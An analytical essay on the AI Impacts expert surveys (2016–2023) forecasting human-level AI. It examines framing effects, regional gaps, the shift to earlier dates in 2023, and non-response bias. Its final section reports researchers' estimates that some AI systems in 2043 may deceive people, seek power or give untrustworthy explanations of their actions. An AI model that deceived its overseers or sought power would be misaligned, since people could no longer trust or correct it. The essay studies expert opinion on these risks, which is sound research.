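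The two versions measure different points on the same curve, so a person who thinks HLMI has an even chance of arriving within forty years should write "40 years" in one and "50%" in the other. The median answer for a 50% chance was forty years in the fixed-probabilities half, but in the fixed-years half the median chance of HLMI within forty years was only 30%.

The two halves can be compared in the same way wherever both happened to give a figure for the same number of years ahead. The medians below come from AI Impacts.

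| What respondents dated | Years ahead | Chance, fixed probabilities | Chance, fixed years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver's job | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver's job | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salesperson's job | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon's job | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| AI researcher's job | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| Explaining a machine's moves in a game | 10 | 50% | 30% |
| HLMI | 40 | 50% | 30% |
| FAOL | 50 | 10% | 3% |

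Only the ten-year figure for truck drivers is the same in both columns. In all other cases, respondents who were given the years were more doubtful, and the figures for AI researchers differ by a factor of five.

The size of the framing effect on HLMI can be estimated in two ways. Respondents given fixed years put the chance of HLMI at 10% within twenty years and 30% within forty. A smooth curve through those points reaches 50% after roughly sixty years, compared with forty for respondents given fixed probabilities. The paper also includes a regression on the logarithm of the number of years each person expected before the chance reached 50%. The coefficient for the fixed-probabilities framing is −0.341, which means that framing shortened the typical wait by about 29% (e^(−0.341) ≈ 0.71). The two estimates roughly agree, although the regression result is only just statistically significant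 (p = 0.044).

Nobody has established why this happens. The researchers saw it in all their prediction questions, and Grace saw it in most of the questions they had tried out earlier on workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, so it is not unique to AI experts. One possible reason, which the survey did not test, is that the fixed-probabilities question assumes HLMI will eventually become 90% likely. Someone who doubts this has to write "never" or make up a huge number, whereas the fixed-years question lets the same person write a small percentage.

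Later surveys found the same effect. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues found that the wait until a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years with fixed probabilities and 34 with fixed years. *Forecasting AI Progress* also found the effect in 2019, and says waits were 57% shorter with fixed probabilities. This looks like a misreading of its regression coefficient, −0.570. Since e^(−0.570) is about 0.57, the waits were 57% as long, or 43% shorter.

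Research on forecasting has not clearly shown which version of the question produces better forecasts, so the 2016 researchers averaged the two. The headline estimate of 45 years therefore depends on that choice as well as on what respondents believed. The wording also affects comparisons with older polls, because Müller and Bostrom used only the fixed-probability version, which yields earlier dates.

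Only one of the 32 tasks directly concerns explainability. Respondents estimated when a machine would be able to explain its choice of moves, in any computer game that machines play well, "in a way that feels concise and complete to a layman". In their combined answers, the chance of this reached 50% after about ten years. An explanation could feel complete to a layman and still be wrong about why the machine chose a move, so the answers aren't a forecast that people would understand game-playing systems by 2026.

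### All tasks or all occupations

In the other wording test, some respondents estimated the date of HLMI directly, while others estimated the date of full automation after answering questions about particular occupations. The second group first estimated when machines would be able to do the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and estimated when that would happen. Finally, they estimated when all occupations would be automatable.

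| What respondents dated | Median 50% wait (fixed probabilities) | Median chance within 20 years (fixed years) |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 years | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 years | 60% |
| Surgeon | 30 years | 20% |
| HLMI | 40 years | 10% |
| AI researcher | 50 years | 1% |
| FAOL | 90 years | 0.01% |
| Occupation named as among the last | 100 years | 0% |

Asking respondents about individual occupations first more than doubled the time until they gave human-level AI a 50% chance, from 40 years to 90. Grace pointed out that the two ways of asking also produced a thousandfold difference in the estimated chance within twenty years. That ratio probably exaggerates the disagreement, because someone who types 0.01% may only mean "practically none".

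If respondents were consistent, FAOL could not come later than HLMI. A job is either one complicated task or a collection of simpler ones, so machines that outperformed people at every task would also do so in every job. In symbols, for any number of years t,

P(FAOL within t years) ≥ P(HLMI within t years).

Two details of the definitions should make FAOL come even earlier. HLMI covers every task, which might include some that belong to no existing occupation. FAOL requires only that machines "could be built" to do each job, while HLMI requires machines that can already do the tasks. Respondents nevertheless put FAOL much later than HLMI.

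The contradiction appears even before the question about all occupations. AI research is a task, or a set of tasks, so HLMI cannot arrive before machines can do an AI researcher's job. Yet respondents put a 50% chance of HLMI ten years earlier than a 50% chance of machines doing that job.

### What could explain the gap

Grace and colleagues found the same kind of gap again in 2022 and 2023, and write that they do not know what causes it. They list several possible causes, but other results from the surveys are evidence against some of them.

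Each person was randomly assigned one of the two questions, so the two groups should have held similar views on average. In 2016, the gap could conceivably have come from chance differences between the groups, because there were only 97 responses on FAOL, split between two framings. Chance is no longer a good explanation, because the gap has appeared in three surveys, the last of which had 774 people answering about FAOL.

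Another difference is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume no major negative disruption to science. People dating FAOL might therefore have allowed for wars or other disasters. To see how much this could explain, suppose that HLMI and FAOL are the same event and that a disruption would prevent it. Then

P(FAOL within 20 years) = P(no disruption) × P(HLMI within 20 years, if no disruption).

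If the gap between the medians of 0.01% and 10% came only from the missing instruction to assume that science would continue, respondents would have to be 99.9% sure of a disaster, since 0.01% is a thousandth of 10%. Even if 0.01% is replaced with a more generous 1%, they would have to be 90% sure. But the people who dated FAOL also gave truck driving a 75% chance of becoming automatable within the same twenty years, again without that instruction. They can't have been that sure of a disaster, so the missing instruction explains little of the gap.

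A more natural explanation is that the HLMI group forgot about physical work, but remembering it would probably not have delayed their dates by decades. A researcher may think of things done at a computer when asked about "every task", and of plumbers and nurses when asked about "occupations". But respondents mostly didn't give late dates to physical work. They put truck driving first among the four jobs and AI research last. In the separate task questions, the 50% wait was under six years for folding laundry as well as a clothing store employee, and 43 years for proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. When the 2023 respondents named occupations that would be among the last to be automated, computing and mathematical jobs were the most common category, followed by jobs in the sciences.

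Another possible explanation is that respondents dated when employers would actually replace people, although the survey told them to think about feasibility, but this doesn't fit the order of their answers well. If they were dating adoption, one would expect late dates for jobs such as truck driving and surgery, where law, custom or public fear might slow employers down. Respondents dated both well before AI research, where employers would probably be quick to adopt anything that worked. Some may still have confused adoption with feasibility for the more distant milestones.

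That leaves the difference between a task and an occupation, and the effect of thinking about particular jobs. Respondents may have read "task" as something short with a clear finish, such as writing a function or checking a proof, although "every task" literally covers longer work too. They could expect machines to do each short task better than people and still doubt that a machine could run a research project for three years, decide which problems matter and notice when an approach has failed. Grace warns of a related problem with the paper's chart of milestones, which mixes narrow tasks with whole jobs. Readers could conclude from the chart that AI research is harder to automate than math research, but the difference may be that respondents were asked about an AI research*er* and about math research.

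Naming jobs first could matter even if "task" and "occupation" mean the same to respondents. A person asked about all jobs at once may judge how fast the field is moving in general, whereas finding the hardest occupation requires imagining a specific obstacle. Respondents seem to have dated the hardest job they could think of and then given roughly the same date for all jobs. Their FAOL answers are almost the same as their answers for the occupation they named as among the last: 90 and 100 years for a 50% chance, and 200 years for a 90% chance in both cases.

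The survey can't distinguish between these last two explanations, because everyone who dated FAOL had first gone through the list. That would take two more groups, one that dates FAOL without a list and one that dates HLMI after naming hard jobs. The result for AI researchers helps a little, because respondents predicted a long wait before that job would be automated, and they did so before they had to search for the last occupation. The search therefore can't have caused that long estimate, although thinking about any concrete job may have.

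Inconsistency probably also plays a part. All occupations cannot be automatable until each one is, so the median wait for FAOL should be at least as long as the wait for the occupation named just before it. In AI Impacts' figures it is ten years shorter, though the paper gives the FAOL median as 100 years, which would remove the contradiction. In aggregate, respondents who had studied in Asia gave a 50% chance that the job of AI researcher would be automatable in 109 years, but that all jobs, including that one, would be automatable in 104. The numbers of people are small, and a few skipped questions could produce differences of this size. But many respondents may have had no settled date in mind and worked one out when asked.

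The results don't show that the earlier date is the better forecast. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) became the headline result because it resembled the question in earlier polls. If the researchers had led with full automation of labor (FAOL), newspapers could have reported, just as accurately, that AI experts thought machines would need more than a century to take over all human work.

### Asia and North America

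Forecasts varied nearly as much with where respondents had studied as with the wording of the question. In aggregate, respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with one from North America. The gap was similar between the two countries with the most respondents, at 28 years for China and 76 for the United States.

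The gap was much smaller for some of the specific jobs:

| Aggregate 50% wait | Studied in Asia | Studied in North America | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 years | 10.6 years | 0.4 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 years | 20.2 years | 10.2 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 years | 41.0 years | 9.6 |
| HLMI | 30 years | 74 years | 44 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 years | 123.6 years | 14.6 |
| FAOL | 104.2 years | 168.6 years | 64.4 |

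(The waits for AI researchers are longer here than in the earlier table because they combine both framings and use fitted curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting and combining such curves takes a number of judgment calls.)

The groups differed most on the two milestones that cover everything people do. They agreed almost exactly on truck driving, which companies were already working to automate in 2016. Researchers from both regions may have known much the same facts about current technology but extrapolated from them differently, or differed in how literally they took the words "every" and "all". The retail result fits this explanation less well, because the wait North Americans predicted was twice as long even though the milestone was supposed to be fairly near.

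The gap between tasks and occupations appears within each region. Among respondents who had studied in Asia, the predicted date for FAOL was 74 years after the one for HLMI, and among those who had studied in North America it was almost 95 years after. A different mix of nationalities among those asked about HLMI and those asked about FAOL therefore can't explain the gap.

A regression on predicted HLMI dates included gender, number of citations, years since starting a PhD, question framing and region. Citations, seniority and gender had no detectable effect. After controlling for the other factors, the typical predicted wait for HLMI was about 2.9 times as long for North American respondents, and about 1.7 times as long for European respondents, as it was for Asian respondents.

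This rules out youth or fewer citations as the reason Asian respondents gave earlier dates, but does not show the actual reason. Their universities may have taught them a more optimistic view of the field, or people who grew up during rapid economic change may expect more of it. They may also have understood the English wording or treated probabilities differently. Region here means where someone took a first degree, and many of the Asian respondents were studying or working elsewhere by 2016. The survey therefore doesn't show that researchers at laboratories in Asia expected HLMI sooner than those in America, and it doesn't separate the effect of country of origin from that of education.

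Later surveys found a gap in the same direction, but it was smaller or the evidence for it was weaker. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that in 2019 researchers who had studied in Asia gave waits 49% shorter than those who had studied in North America, but the coefficient in its table for that model is −0.472, which corresponds to about 38%. It also notes that none of its significant regression results would survive a correction for the number of variables tested, and that a person's undergraduate region gives the wrong origin in up to 20% of cases. In 2023 the difference was 11 years, but Grace and colleagues compared Asia with all other regions combined, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier gap of 44 years.

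With a gap this large, the aggregate date depends on who publishes at the conferences. If more of the researchers had studied in Asia, it would have been earlier without anyone changing their mind.

The researchers used public profiles to compare respondents with a random sample of 399 non-respondents. (They counted 406 respondents here, not 352, and did not explain the difference.) On average, non-respondents had more citations (4,528 against 2,741) and more years in the field (11.1 against 8.6). The paper calls such differences small, which seems an understatement, but neither trait predicted HLMI dates, so they probably did little to bias the results. Region did predict the dates, but similar shares of the two groups had studied in Asia (30.5% of respondents and 34.3% of non-respondents). This check would not detect differences in opinion between people with similar careers. For example,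 it would miss a tendency for people who found the topic silly to stop at the first page.

The paper also uses Walsh's survey to argue that experts outside machine learning give similar dates for HLMI. The medians of his two expert groups were within a decade of the ESPAI median for the same question format. This is fair evidence that specialists in different branches of AI had similar medians in 2016 and 2017, but people within each group could still disagree widely, as the ESPAI respondents did.

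### Thinking that colleagues agree

Respondents did not seem to realize how much they disagreed. Some of them rated how far they thought they differed from "the typical AI researcher" about when HLMI would exist, choosing from "a lot", "a moderate amount" and "not much". More than half chose "not much".

Grace took this to mean that researchers don't know how much their predictions vary. That is plausible, since few of them probably had much reason to compare dates. Researchers who mostly discuss the subject with people from similar backgrounds might also hear a narrower range of views than the survey collected.

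The answers do not strictly contradict each other, however. The question was about the *typical* researcher, and many people in any group are fairly close to the middle, even if the rest are widely spread. It also left respondents to decide how many years counted as "a moderate amount". Most were also very unsure of their own dates. In the fixed-probabilities half, the median wait was 15 years for a 10% chance of HLMI and 100 years for a 90% chance. Someone that uncertain may see little disagreement with a colleague whose 50% year is three decades later.

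Researchers' impression that they agree about when HLMI will arrive is poor evidence that their forecasts are close. In the 2016 survey, the aggregate dates of Chinese and American respondents were 48 years apart. When AI Impacts asked again in 2023 how much respondents thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, 44% chose "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot".

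## The surveys of 2019 to 2023 and the move to earlier dates

For six years after the first ESPAI, researchers' forecast dates for human-level AI hardly changed. Baobao Zhang, who had worked on that survey, ran another with colleagues in late 2019. They wrote to all 2,652 people who had published at ICML or NeurIPS the year before, and *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that 524 (20%) replied. Only 296 gave usable forecasts, perhaps partly because a technical error had dropped some questions from part of the mailing. In aggregate, they gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same calculation to the 2016 answers, they got 2058.

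The dates are close even though the milestones differ. The 2019 respondents estimated when machines would collectively be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This milestone leaves out up to a tenth of the tasks and doesn't require machines to be cheaper than people, so it should arrive before machines that outperform people at everything. Either researchers had become a little more pessimistic about the pace of progress since 2016, or they were estimating when human-level AI in general would arrive and paid little attention to the exact definition.

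### The same people three years later

Zhang and colleagues also wrote again to the 352 people who had answered in 2016, and gave them the original definition of HLMI. Eighty-four replied, and the researchers could match 49 of them to their earlier forecasts. As a group, these 49 had given HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2062. Their new date was 2076, so in a little over three years the wait they forecast had grown from 46 years to 57.

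The change is not statistically significant with so few people. It is still useful evidence because it compares the same people over time, while the other comparisons between surveys involve different groups of researchers. Of those who replied again, 14% had studied in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply again. This difference could help explain why the group's dates are late, but it could not explain why they became later.

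Over the same period, forecasts for narrower tasks mostly moved the other way. Of 18 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the new respondents of 2019 gave earlier dates for 13. They expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey, even though the 2019 question required someone to have done it publicly and the 2016 question asked only when it would be feasible. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recent progress in language models may be the reason. Yet the 2019 respondents did not give an earlier date for human-level AI, and their dates for it had no significant correlation with their dates for the tasks. Many of them apparently did not treat progress on the tasks as evidence that machines would soon do everything else.

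### Thirteen years in fourteen months

Grace and colleagues repeated the ESPAI in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023. In 2022 they wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 738 replied (17%). In 2023 they wrote to every researcher from six venues whose address they could find, and 2,778 replied (15%). The six venues were NeurIPS, ICML, the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

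| Survey | HLMI answers | HLMI, 10% year | HLMI, 50% year | FAOL answers | FAOL, 10% year | FAOL, 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 | 2025 | 2061 | 97 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 461 | 2029 | 2060 | 202 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 | 774 | 2037 | 2116 |

(AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059. Small changes to its code and data cleaning later moved it by a year.)

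Between 2016 and 2022, the 50% year for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the one for FAOL moved 26 years later. In 2023, about fourteen months after the 2022 survey, respondents put HLMI 13 years earlier than in 2022 and FAOL 48 years earlier. The 10% years also moved earlier from 2022 to 2023, but were still slightly later than in 2016.

Chance is unlikely to explain why the dates for both HLMI and FAOL moved earlier. Grace and colleagues tested this among respondents given the fixed-probabilities framing, using averages that leave out the most extreme answers. The average wait until a 50% chance of HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4 years. For FAOL it was 37.5 years shorter, but the interval runs from 13 to 62 years, so the size of that change is very uncertain.

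The four added venues don't explain the move to earlier dates either. In the 2023 survey, the 50% year for HLMI differed by only a quarter of a year between people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and people who had published only at the new venues. For FAOL the difference was about six years, which is small compared with the 48-year move. Respondents from the original two conferences made up 58% of the sample, so their dates must have moved about as far as the whole group's.

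Respondents were also more likely to finish the survey in 2023 (95%) than in 2022 (73%). This could matter for questions near the end, but drop-out probably had little effect on the dates, because about 90% of respondents in both years gave a usable answer on either HLMI or FAOL (663 of 738 in 2022 and 2,488 of 2,778 in 2023).

A change in where respondents came from would also have to be implausibly large to explain the 13-year move. In 2023, people who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. With a gap of that size, even a switch from a sample where nobody had studied in Asia to one where everyone had would not move the date by 13 years. The gap may have been wider in 2022, as it was in 2016, but the mix of regions would still have had to change a great deal in just over a year.

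The most likely explanation is therefore that many researchers changed their minds, although nobody recontacted the 2022 respondents to find out how many did. The wait until a 50% chance of HLMI fell from about 38 years to 24, and the wait for FAOL fell from 142 to 93. These changes differ in years, but both are cuts of roughly 35%. Researchers' forecasts would shift this way if they had concluded that AI was advancing about one and a half times as fast as they had thought, and had shortened all their long-range forecasts by the same proportion.

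Their forecasts for narrower tasks changed less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 had earlier forecast dates and 11 had later ones, and on average the dates moved one year earlier. Since a year had also passed, the average wait had shortened by about two years. Most of these waits were around ten years or less, so they couldn't have shortened by many years, but the reduction was probably still less than 35%.

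Grace and colleagues also estimated a date indirectly. They asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI, and how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. Assuming a constant speed, the median projection was that the area would reach human level in 19 years, which is fairly close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But as the paper describes it, the calculation divides the years worked by the fraction covered, which gives the time for the whole distance rather than the time remaining. For someone who has worked for five years and seen a quarter of the distance covered, the result is 20 years, although only 15 remain. If the researchers did exactly this, the projections should be shorter. Most respondents also thought that progress had sped up during their careers, which would shorten them further. Reaching human level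 in a typical area is still different from machines being able to do every task.

### What ChatGPT can explain

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two surveys. Grace and colleagues list it among the events of an unusual year, along with GPT-4, competing chatbots from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, two widely signed open letters about AI safety, and governments' first steps towards regulation. They did not ask respondents why their views had changed, so any influence from ChatGPT has to be inferred from the timing and from which answers changed.

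The answers about tasks give this explanation some support. In the test described above, the predicted wait fell by a statistically significant amount for seven of the 32 tasks, compared with the one or two expected by chance. Five of the seven involve language: writing a bestseller, transcribing speech, translating speech after learning from subtitled films, and answering two kinds of open-ended question. The wait for a bestseller fell the most, by about six years. There was no clear change for folding laundry, assembling LEGO or driving a truck. Researchers who had spent a year using chatbots might well have revised their forecasts in this way. Two other results fit less well. The wait for a two-legged robot that could outrun the fastest people over five kilometres fell by three and a half years, and the wait for publishable mathematical theorems did not fall at all.

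It's harder to explain why better chatbots would bring forward the date for every task by 13 years. The 2019 respondents expected an AI bestseller 25 years sooner than those of 2016 had, but didn't expect HLMI any sooner, so progress in language evidently doesn't always change researchers' view of HLMI. Perhaps ChatGPT and GPT-4 had more effect because each could do many different things more convincingly than earlier language models. Or perhaps the open letters and the publicity made early dates more respectable, and researchers were partly responding to each other. The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations. With only one survey on each side of ChatGPT's release, they also can't separate its effect from that of anything else that happened that year.

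A good explanation for the move does not make 2047 a better forecast than 2060. Researchers may have corrected a mistake they should have noticed years earlier, or overreacted to one impressive product.

### How far individuals disagreed

An aggregate date doesn't show how much the respondents disagreed. Grace and colleagues show the disagreement by plotting a random selection of individual forecasts, which they describe as covering a wide range. They also warn that the confidence band around the 2023 aggregate is narrower than in 2022 because more people answered, not because respondents' views had converged.

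Their significance test allows a rough estimate of the disagreement. The interval of 7.6 to 17.4 years implies a standard error of about 2.5 years for the difference between the two surveys. About 230 people answered this version of the HLMI question in 2022, if it went to half of the group, and 875 in 2023. If s is the standard deviation of the individual answers, then

2.5 ≈ s × √(1/230 + 1/875),

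which makes s about 34 years. This treats the averages in the test as ordinary ones and assumes that opinions varied equally in both years, so it indicates only the order of magnitude. But the test had already left out the most extreme answers, so the full range was wider still. Two researchers picked at random from the same survey would probably have differed by more than the 13 years that separate the two aggregates.

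Region was the only background trait that clearly predicted dates in 2023. Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of time in the field or number of citations, but they tested these on only about 200 people, divided into four groups of 36 to 65. If individual answers vary by 34 years, the averages of two groups of 55 would have to differ by about 13 years to be statistically significant. The comparison could therefore easily miss a gap in HLMI dates between senior and junior researchers as large as the gap between regions.

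Fewer results are available by workplace. Grace and colleagues report no significant association between working in industry or academia and views on HLMI, but they do not publish separate dates for the two groups. They do give separate figures for the long-run effects of HLMI, and the median respondent in each group gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Those figures don't show whether people at AI companies expected HLMI sooner than university researchers did.

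### Who answered, and why it might matter

About 85% of the people who received the 2023 survey did not take part, and critics have suggested that those who did were unusually worried about AI. Grace, who has led all four surveys, defended them against this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' methodology FAQ of October 2025. Much of the FAQ concerns the respondents' estimates of the risk of human extinction, but the same arguments apply to their predicted dates, because someone drawn to the survey by fear of advanced AI may also expect it soon.

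The FAQ defends the ESPAI's low response rate of 15% by citing a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys. The median rate in that analysis was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was around 10%. This comparison shows only that the ESPAI's rate is no worse than that of similar surveys, and a survey with a typical response rate can still produce a biased result.

To limit self-selection, Grace and colleagues paid respondents and kept the invitation vague, as they had in 2016. This time the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". They offered $50, after a trial in which payment clearly raised the response rate, and sent at least four reminders. However, the invitation named some of the organisers and linked to earlier surveys, which could have revealed more about the topic. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything,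 possibly after seeing up to three pages of questions.

AI Impacts accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to respond, but argues that there are too few of them to matter much. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. That number gives a limit on how far such people could have distorted the date. Suppose that all of them were certain of HLMI by 2047. Without them, the average probability for that year among the remaining 92.4% would be

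(50% − 7.6%) / 0.924 ≈ 46%.

Even if every enthusiast held the most extreme views possible, removing them all would lower the estimated chance of HLMI by 2047 only from 50% to 46%. A small group of enthusiasts is therefore unlikely to have produced the early date, provided that respondents described their own interest accurately.

The evidence on worry itself is more confusing. AI Impacts points out that people who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of extinction, 5%, as respondents overall. But in a table in the journal paper, 71% of those who had thought a lot about these impacts gave more than a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. These shares are hard to reconcile with the paper's overall figure of 38% unless almost nobody who had thought about the subject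 a moderate amount gave more than a 10% chance, so the table probably contains a mistake.

Some critics also suspect the organisers of wanting results that please their funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to the FAQ, the organisers have little reason to please anyone because money for such work has been easy to find, and much of it went to paying respondents, which would be an odd expense for someone who wanted a biased sample. In 2022, Grace also sent invitations under several combinations of affiliations and logos and saw no systematic difference in response rates, though she admits that this was not a careful experiment. These replies seem adequate on the question of the sample. Funders or organisers could also influence which questions a survey contains and which result gets the most attention, but outsiders can check this because Grace and colleagues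 published the questions and the anonymized data and registered their analysis in advance.

### What the test of participation bias leaves open

As the most direct check, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 people who had responded to the 2023 survey and 589 who had not. They compared the two groups by gender, region, PhD start year, citations, and whether they worked in industry or academia. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the overall rate, and people who had studied in Asia responded at 84% of it.

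Of these traits, only region was clearly linked to dates. People who had studied in Asia made up 39% of the respondents in the regional comparison. If they had responded as often as everyone else, their share would have been about 46% (39 divided by 0.84). Their dates were 11 years earlier, so adding these seven percentage points would make the aggregate date less than a year earlier. On this evidence, the survey's HLMI date is slightly too late, whereas critics suspect it is too early.

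The shortage of industry researchers may affect the dates the surveys report. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues also found that respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia. If researchers at the leading companies know of results that others have not seen, the surveys underrepresent some of the best-informed people. The published results don't give separate dates for industry and academia, so readers can't work out how much this would change the aggregate.

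Like the comparison in 2016, the test can't detect differences of opinion between people with similar careers, and the possible error is large because the non-respondents are so numerous. Since the aggregate is an average of individual probabilities, the figure for everyone invited would be

P(all) = 0.15 × P(respondents) + 0.85 × P(non-respondents).

Respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. If non-respondents would have given an average of 35%, the average for the whole group would be about 37%, and its 50% year would be later than 2047. An average of 65% among non-respondents would raise the whole group's to about 63% and make its 50% year earlier. The comparison of careers doesn't rule out either possibility.

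There is a little direct evidence of people refusing because of their views. In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link for explaining why they had declined. Of tens of thousands, twelve used it, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. That is far too few answers to estimate how common this motive is. People who said they had no time are also hard to classify, since they might have found time for a subject they took more seriously. AI Impacts suggests a better test, which is to offer some people much more than $50 and see how the answers change. If researchers who respond only for a large payment gave the same dates as the rest, the objection would be much weaker.

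This uncertainty affects the level of the forecasts more than the change between 2022 and 2023. Response rates were similar in the two surveys, so participation bias could explain the 13-year move only if a different kind of person had started to respond. That's possible after a year of constant AI news, but the effect would have to be very large.

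## What researchers said in 2023 about understanding AI systems

Besides asking when machines would match or surpass people, AI Impacts used its October 2023 survey to add two questions about whether people would be able to understand what AI systems do. One was about the reasons for AI systems' choices in 2028, and the other was about traits some systems might have in 2043. The respondents came from the same 2,778 researchers who dated HLMI and FAOL. Their answers therefore have the same weakness, which is that 85% of the people invited did not take part.

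### The true reasons for a choice in 2028

In the first question, Grace and colleagues asked 912 people whether users of "typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028" would be able to know the "true reasons" for a system's choice. They counted users as able to know these reasons only if the system "correctly explains its internal decision-making process in a way humans can understand", whether or not the decision itself was correct.

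Respondents chose one of five answers, each with a range of probabilities:

| Answer | Probability | Share of respondents | Share giving this answer or a higher one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 26% | 100% |
| Unlikely | 10–40% | 35% | 75% |
| Even odds | 40–60% | 20% | 40% |
| Likely | 60–90% | 15% | 20% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 5% | 5% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

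Two figures circulate for the share of researchers who believed leading AI models would truthfully explain their reasoning by 2028, 5% and 20%, and both come from this table. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reported that "only 5% believed" this, but that figure counts only the people who answered "very likely". Adding those who answered "likely" gives 20%, which Grace and colleagues highlight in their preprint as the share who thought it more likely than not. Another 20% answered "even odds", so a reader checking the figure in the table could easily mistake that row for the source.

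The survey's publications also contain errors. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the web page with the results, gives 5% for both "very unlikely" and "very likely", so its five shares add up to only 80%. The journal version correctly gives 26% for "very unlikely" but misprints the range for "even odds" as 20% instead of 40–60%.

"Only 5%" makes researchers look closer to unanimous than they were. Taking the middle of each range as the typical answer within it, the average probability was

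(26×5 + 35×25 + 20×50 + 15×75 + 5×95) / 101 ≈ 36%.

The average would be about 25% if everyone had meant the lowest number in their range, and about 47% if everyone had meant the highest. So respondents on average gave users a less than even chance of knowing the true reasons, perhaps one in three. Four in ten thought the odds were about even or better.

VentureBeat wrongly implied that respondents had predicted when AI would start to puzzle humans, reporting that it would be able to do so "by as soon as 2028." Grace and colleagues chose 2028 because it was five years away, and respondents only judged how likely it was that users would know the true reasons for an AI system's choices by then. Researchers already could not explain most of what large neural networks did in 2023, so someone who answered "very unlikely" may have expected this to continue.

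### What would count as knowing the true reasons

Under the survey's definition, an explanation has to be correct and people have to be able to understand it. Respondents who answered "unlikely" may have expected AI systems to give clear but false explanations, or may have thought a correct explanation would be too complicated for anyone to follow. Only the second group would agree that AI was about to exceed human comprehension, and the results don't show how many respondents were in it.

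The definition also requires the AI itself to do the explaining. If researchers in 2028 could trace any decision through a system's internal workings, but the system's own account of its decisions was unreliable, the literal answer to the survey question would be no, even though people would understand the system quite well. A system that always explained itself correctly would meet the definition even if users had no way to check, but it seems wrong to say that users *know* the true reasons if they can't tell a correct explanation from a plausible false one. Respondents had to decide for themselves how to treat such cases.

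The survey asked about how AI systems choose and set aside whether their choices are correct, so its question differs from the one Yampolskiy discusses. In his chess example, the forced checkmate shows a player why the queen sacrifice wins, but not how the engine came to choose it. People may therefore still be able to judge what AI systems suggest in 2028, even if they are unlikely to know the systems' true reasons.

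Explaining a machine's game moves to a layman is a lower standard, since the explanation only has to feel complete. But this milestone was in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so it gives some indication of whether researchers became more hopeful about explanation after ChatGPT. Among respondents given the fixed-probabilities framing, the average predicted wait until a 50% chance of reaching it was 1.8 years shorter in 2023, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.8 years shorter to 1.3 years longer. By the same measure, the average wait for HLMI fell by 12.5 years. Researchers seem to have revised their views of what AI would be able to do much more than their views of how well it would explain itself, although game moves are a narrow example.

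Grace and colleagues asked about AI systems' true reasons because they see reasoning that people can't interpret as a risk factor. Such reasoning could conceal unfair bias or a capable system's pursuit of something harmful. Many respondents probably shared some of this concern. Of the 1,329 people who answered a question about AI safety research, 70% wanted society to give it more priority. The question's first example of this research was making machine learning algorithms easier for humans to interpret, but other examples included formal verification and policy research, so the answers don't show how many respondents would prioritize interpretability by itself.

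### What some systems might be like in 2043

The other new question listed eleven traits. For each trait, about 650 people judged the chance that "at least some" leading AI systems would have it in 2043. These are the traits that bear most on whether people could follow or trust what AI systems do, together with one about ability for comparison:

| Trait of at least some systems in 2043 | Result |
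|---|---|
| Find unexpected ways to achieve goals | 82.3% answered "likely" or "very likely" |
| Talk like a human expert on most topics | 81.4% answered "likely" or "very likely" |
| Frequently behave in ways that surprise humans | 69.1% answered "likely" or "very likely" |
| People can trust them to explain their actions accurately | Median answer "even chance" |
| Deceive people | Median answer "even chance" or higher |
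| Take actions to attain power | Median answer below "even chance" |

(The result for deception follows from Grace and colleagues' remark that attaining power was the only one of the eleven traits with a median below "even chance".)

These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities. The 69% who called surprising behavior likely could have meant anything from just over a 60% chance to near certainty. Not all respondents were confident. No more than 55% of them rated any trait "very likely", so at least 27% of all respondents must have chosen only "likely" for unexpected ways of achieving goals.

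The words "at least some" also make a big difference. The statement about surprising behavior would be true if one leading model in 2043 often surprised people, even if most AI systems behaved as expected. VentureBeat dropped these words when it reported that a large majority of participants thought "models" would have the first three traits, which makes the result sound like a prediction about AI in general.

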